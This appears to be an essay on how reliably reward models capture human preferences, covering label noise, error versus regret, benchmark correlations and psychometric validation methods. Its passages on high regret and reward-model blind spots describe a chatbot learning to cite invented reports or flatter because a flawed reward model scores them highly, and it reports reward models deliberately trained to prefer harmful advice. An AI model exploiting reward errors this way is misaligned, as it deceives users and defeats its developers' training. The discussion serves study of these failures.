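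The errors did much more damage when they were concentrated on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the models lost nearly all of the preference signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. When people repeat their choices, a habit such as picking the longer answer when two seem equally good could settle close calls the same way every time. The person would then look more consistent while giving the model misleading labels on close calls, where errors do the most damage.

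Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The uncorrupted model's picks had an average quality score 0.335 higher than random picks, but picks by the model trained with half of the labels swapped scored almost no higher than random. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem, because this model's accuracy had fallen to chance. The quality scores also came from the uncorrupted model, which gave its own picks an advantage.

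Wu's test labels were unaltered, but real annotators would make errors in the test data as well as the training data. If a model is right on 62% of clean pairs and someone swaps 30% of the test labels at random, its measured accuracy falls to about 55%. A developer would then have to work out whether the low accuracy came from the model or the labels. A retest can help, because if annotators often contradicted their earlier choices, that would suggest that no model could have scored much higher.

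Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels must also agree to some extent with people's true ranking. The guarantee is fairly weak, since even 99% agreement with the labels ensures at most about 60% agreement with the true ranking. It also applies only to models that disagree with fewer than 15% of the labels, which excludes the memory-aware model. More importantly, the proof assumes that annotators are at least as likely to be right as wrong, however close the two answers are, so their errors can make a preference less clear but can't consistently reverse it. Someone who keeps choosing an answer that they would reject on reflection violates this assumption.

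### Low error and high regret

A reward model can also be accurate on almost all of its data and still lead a chatbot to behave badly. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error on the data guarantees low regret, which measures how much worse the resulting behaviour is than the best available, according to the true reward. But how low the error must be depends on the dataset. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret.

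Suppose the man who shows his business plans to a chatbot can get a careful review, a vague one, or one that cites an invented market report. Their true values to him are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third 1.2. Only 1% of the answers in the data cite invented reports, so the average error is 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. But a chatbot that maximises the score will cite an invented report every time, which is the worst of the three for him.

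An average error below 0.01 would prevent that in this dataset, because the invented report could no longer outscore the careful review. If invented reports made up only 0.1% of the data, the error would have to be below 0.001. The rarer the bad answer is, the less its score affects the average error, but the chatbot can still learn to produce it.

The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, β · KL, helps only up to a point. With this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). If 59% of the original answers are careful, 40% vague and 1% invented, the results are:

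| Penalty | Careful | Vague | Invented | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.79 |
| β = 0.1 | 89% | 0.4% | 11% | 0.89 |
| β = 0.05 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.52 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0.003 |

Mild optimisation makes the chatbot better on average, even though it invents reports more often, while stronger optimisation makes it almost worthless. Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch between error and regret can persist with this kind of penalty. Combining several reward models, another common precaution, makes them more robust to unfamiliar data but doesn't fully remove blind spots that a chatbot can exploit, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

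A retest wouldn't reveal the problem, because even if the man repeated all his choices for a year, hardly any would involve an invented report. His consistency would show that he has steady preferences among the answers he has seen, but the developer needs to know how the reward model scores the answers the chatbot will learn to give.

### Whether accuracy predicts the results of training

How serious this is depends partly on how developers use the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. They then had each model choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, so accuracy was a good guide to performance when the reward model only had to select from existing answers.

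Benchmark accuracy was a much rougher guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. The least accurate reward models did worse, but those with benchmark scores from about 50% to 68% gave similarly good results when their training matched the language model's. Some reward models with top scores gave poor results because they had started from a different base model from the language model's. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good results but not sufficient.

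*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. During reinforcement learning, the language model learns from differences between the scores of the answers it is likely to give. If those scores are nearly equal, it has little to learn from, even if they are in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum training time grows as the variance of these scores shrinks, so training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

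They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the language model more slowly than some much less accurate ones. Disappointing results after training therefore don't prove that a reward model has learned the wrong preferences. Over longer training, though, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could make the language model worse.

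The experiment also showed that a reward model's accuracy depends heavily on which answers it is tested on. One reward model, trained entirely on answers from an existing dataset, correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was supposed to train. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern trained the language model poorly and tended to lead it to exploit their errors. The same problem arises if people's repeated choices are between answers from an old set, because a reward model can predict those choices well and still misjudge what a new chatbot writes.

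Standard accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tests measures that give more weight to errors likely to harm training. These measures usually predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

There is less evidence on individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how closely three benchmarks' rankings of reward models on personal preferences match the models' performance in use. For the best benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward models selected answers and 0.37 when they trained a language model with PPO. For the other two, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. These correlations are much lower than the 0.87 in *RewardBench 2*, but the values suggest that only about six reward models were ranked. With so few, even a correlation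 of 0.37 could easily be due to chance, and the true correlation could also be much higher.

A reward model can even have high average accuracy when one of its preferences is reversed. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers deliberately trained reward models on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two of these models preferred harmful advice in 86–97% of test pairs, including pairs on subjects outside the training examples. Yet their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of another reward model that nobody had tampered with. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a complete reversal, but a reward model of one person could still be right about hundreds of everyday comparisons and wrong about the few that involve what the person cares about most.

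## Observations that separate the rival explanations

Repeated choices can't show whether a model has learned a value or a stable bias, so a developer needs observations that are more likely under one explanation than under the other.

### Ten repeats and one disclosure

Suppose a man shows a chatbot his business plans and picks whichever answer praises them most. A reward model predicts that he will do so again. It may have learned something he values, such as encouragement; a stable bias, such as a weakness for flattery that he would rather not have; or noise, a chance pattern in random choices. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, these explanations start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

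Suppose also that his later choices match the prediction 90% of the time under value or bias, and 50% of the time under noise. He repeats the comparison ten times, and nine choices match. The probability of this result is

10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.39 under value or bias, and

10 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.01 under noise.

To update the probabilities, we multiply each one by the probability of the result and rescale them so that they add up to 1. Noise falls below 1%, but value and bias end up level:

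| Explanation | At the start | After 9 matches in 10 | After the choice also survives disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.40 | 0.497 | 0.795 |
| Stable bias | 0.40 | 0.497 | 0.199 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A thousand more repeats wouldn't separate value from bias, because each one multiplies both by the same number.

The developer then tells him that the answer he keeps choosing calls his plan brilliant without mentioning any of its figures, and he chooses it again. Suppose the probability of this is 0.8 if he values encouragement, 0.2 if he has a weakness for flattery and 0.5 if he answers at random. This choice raises the probability that he values encouragement to about 0.80. If he had switched to the critical answer, that probability would have fallen to about 0.20.

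The result depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 and on the starting probabilities. With 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the probability of value would rise only to about 0.60. With the original ratio, someone who initially thought bias three times as likely as value would end up thinking value only slightly more likely than bias.

### Changing the question

Rewording the question tests whether the man built his preference from cues in the wording. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content with slightly different wording. But rewording can also change what is being asked, since the man could sensibly pick one answer as "better" and the other as "more useful". And a weakness for flattery should survive most rewording, because the flattery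 is in the answers.

A larger change would be to have the man write down what kind of feedback he wants before he sees any answers. This tests for habits that arise when he compares answers, such as picking the longer one. It can mislead if he is too embarrassed to ask for praise, and a disagreement between the two methods doesn't show which one is wrong.

Close agreement doesn't make two methods interchangeable either. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) give an example of two measures that correlate at 0.9 with each other, but at 0.22 and −0.22 with a third quantity. A reward model's scores could likewise track fairly closely how much the man values each answer and still favour longer answers even though he slightly prefers shorter ones.

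### Asking the person to think again

Disclosing a suspected influence is the most direct test of a stable bias, but it hints at what the researcher expects. A participant may switch answers to seem sensible, or stick to the original choice out of irritation. To measure the effect of the hint, the researcher could tell a random half of participants something equally unflattering about the answer they didn't choose, such as that its harsh tone makes it sound more expert than it is. Disclosure also works only for influences that researchers already suspect.

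Letting the man reflect before choosing tests whether his preference is an impulse. He could wait a day, write down the best reason for each answer and then choose. If he picks praise only when he has to decide at once, he may be acting on impulse. But some reasons are harder to put into words than others. "It kept me going" may sound weak next to "it found an error in my costs", even if it matters more to him. Reflection could also create a new preference instead of uncovering an old one.

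### Looking beyond the comparisons

Real stakes give people a reason to answer carefully and honestly. If the man pays for a subscription to the flattering chatbot, he probably wasn't clicking at random. But what he buys also depends on what he can afford and what else is available. Real stakes are also a poor test of bias, since the unwilling addict spends his own money on the drug.

His later verdict can take account of consequences that he couldn't see when he chose. After the bank has decided on his loan, a researcher could ask whether he is glad that he got praise. But he may be judging his luck with the bank or defending his past choices. Randomly assigning people to praise or criticism and comparing their verdicts would control for luck, but it wouldn't help if months of praise had changed the standards by which people judge.

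Predictions on new kinds of cases test what the model has learned. If it has learned only length, it will predict that the man prefers a long critical answer to a short flattering one, and his choice will show whether that is right. The model may also fail because the text is unfamiliar, or because the two answers are so close that his own choice varies, which limits how accurate any model can be. And it can pass because some other feature, such as a friendly opening line, still accompanies the praise.

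### Several traits, several methods

Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that every test score mixes the trait with the method used to measure it. A classmate's rating of a child's honesty may reflect both the child's honesty and how much the classmate likes the child. Researchers who measure only one trait with one method can't separate the trait's effect on the score from the method's.

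Their solution is to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. They set four requirements:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially.
2. They should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

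Meeting the first requirement is called convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity, which is whether a test distinguishes the trait it is meant to measure from other traits.

Campbell and Fiske apply this to data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Classmates' ratings were fairly reliable, at 0.74 to 0.89. But the ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while each correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates may have been recording little more than a general impression of each child. The low agreement is also partly due to the word-association test, whose reliability was only 0.28 to 0.42.

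Campbell and Fiske also treat reliability and validity as regions on a continuum, which runs from agreement between "maximally similar" methods (reliability) to agreement between "maximally different" ones (validity). Asking the same question on another day and in another mood changes the method only slightly. Consistency across time and mood is therefore somewhat more informative than agreement on an immediate retest, but still much closer to reliability than to validity.

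### A small design for chatbot preferences

Suppose researchers use two methods to measure how much people like encouragement and practical detail in a chatbot's answers. People compare pairs of answers, and they also rate from 0 to 100 how much of each feature they want. Both features make answers longer, so someone who always picks the longer answer will seem to like both. So will someone who gives high ratings to everything.

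The researchers hold three sessions, two weeks apart. A random half of the participants watch a sad film clip before the second session and a neutral clip before the others. The other half watch sad clips before the first and third sessions and a neutral one before the second. Each person gets 12 scores (2 tastes × 2 methods × 3 sessions), which give 66 correlations.

The first and third sessions share a mood but are four weeks apart, while neighbouring sessions differ in mood and are two weeks apart. If scores from the first and third sessions agree more closely than scores from neighbouring sessions, mood is probably affecting the scores, because gradual drift would make neighbouring sessions agree more closely.

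The invented correlations below show two possible results. Except in the top row, they compare sessions in different moods.

| Scores compared | If people have distinct tastes | If habits of answering dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Same taste, same method, same mood | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same taste, same method | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Same taste, different methods | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Different tastes, same method | 0.15 | 0.60 |
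| Different tastes, different methods | 0 | 0 |

Someone who only repeated the same measurements would find 0.80 and 0.75 whether people have distinct tastes or habits dominate, and would conclude that preferences were stable across time and mood. Comparing methods shows what is stable. Taste contributes 0.60 of the 0.75 and the method 0.15 if people have distinct tastes, while taste contributes 0.15 and the method 0.60 if habits dominate.

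Even the better result wouldn't rule out a bias that affects both methods. Someone with a weakness for flattery may both choose it and ask for it, so the researchers would need to add a test, such as disclosing the flattery or asking for a later verdict. The result would also describe differences between people in general, so the methods could still fail for a particular person.

Whether a response pattern counts as a method effect depends partly on what the researchers want to know. Campbell and Fiske note that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. A tendency to pick longer answers distorts a measure of how much people like encouragement, but it may be a real preference in someone who likes thorough answers.

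### Willingness to take risks

Researchers have measured people's willingness to take risks in many ways. Questionnaires ask people how willing they are. In behavioural tasks, people choose between gambles or decide how far to pump up a virtual balloon, often for real money. Other measures count risky activities, such as smoking.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 such measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and 109 of them took the measures again six months later. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. The average correlations were:

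| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire and its own repeat | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| A behavioural task and its own repeat | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Two different questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two different behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| A questionnaire and a behavioural task | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

For repeated measurements, Bagaïni and colleagues report a reliability estimate that allows for real change over time, so the two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable. But in both, people's answers to a questionnaire predict their later answers to the same questionnaire fairly well, but their choices in a task hardly at all. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives a rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more.

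Random error lowers these correlations. Correcting for it raises Frey and colleagues' average correlation from 0.06 to about 0.11 (0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46)), which leaves most of the gap.

A Dutch study of 4,282 people found much better agreement after a more careful correction, but mainly between measures of the same kind. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, repeated their measures so that they could separate out the error, a technique they took from Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*. The correlations changed as follows:

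| Measures compared | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two paid tasks | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two questionnaire items | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| A paid task and a questionnaire item | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

So error explains a good deal of the disagreement between one gamble and another, but much less of the disagreement between gambles and questionnaires.

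The questionnaires also have problems with discriminant validity. Chapman and colleagues analysed data from about 13,000 people who rated their own willingness to take risks and made paid choices. The self-ratings correlated more strongly with how much money people gave away in a test of altruism than with their choices between risky options. Four of the six self-ratings had this kind of problem, even after a correction for error.

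Chapman and colleagues treat the paid choices as the standard, but the questionnaires did better when Bokern and colleagues compared both kinds of measure with seven types of behaviour outside the study, mostly using official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. Every questionnaire item was significantly related to at least six of the seven, while no paid task was significantly related to more than three. People who rated themselves one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to have investments. Some of that link may be circular, since people may call themselves risk-takers because they own shares.

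Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference, a statistical summary of what their measures had in common, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 over six months. Combining measures doesn't guarantee this stability, since a factor based on several gambling tasks was not much more stable than the tasks themselves. The general factor also captured little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. People seem to have a stable general attitude to risk, but many tasks meant to reveal it barely measure it.

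In pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, people also choose in an artificial setting, so the comparisons could have the same weakness as the gambling tasks. They may have less of it, because choosing between two pieces of advice is closer to using a chatbot than pumping a virtual balloon is to investing. Retesting people on the comparisons alone won't show whether the comparisons share the weakness.

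### Tests that rely on human judgment

The man's reflections, his later verdict and even the claim that two questions mean the same thing all depend on somebody's judgment, so a sceptic can reasonably object that the tests only replace one doubtful judgment with another. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values supports this objection, because what the man says about his choices is also behaviour.

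However, a fallible test can still be useful, but its errors must have different causes from errors in the choices it checks. Campbell and Fiske say that independence is "a matter of degree" and that in practice we can hope for at most evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement about a trait beyond what shared methods would produce.

Repeated verdicts are stronger evidence when they are independent of each other. Suppose the man in the earlier example still chooses praise after the disclosure, and months later says he is glad he did. If the later verdict is as informative as the disclosure test and independent of it, the probability of value rises from about 0.80 to 0.94. If there is a 50% chance that he is just repeating what he said after the disclosure, it rises only to about 0.85. Ten verdicts that all come from his wish to appear consistent would add very little.

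The assumed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are also judgments, but researchers can partly check them. They could add groundless praise to randomly chosen answers, identify people who start picking those answers, and then tell them the praise was added. The share who keep their choice would give a rough estimate of how often a bias survives disclosure. It would be rough because some of these people may value praise, and a lifelong weakness for flattery may be harder to overcome than one that began during the experiment.

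The tests assume that people who learn what influenced a choice are more likely to stand by it if it expresses their values. No experiment can prove this, and someone who believes that people's values are whatever they choose will see no reason to accept it. But the assumption is much weaker than assuming that people are always right about themselves, and most people already rely on it when they ask a friend, "Are you sure that's what you want?"
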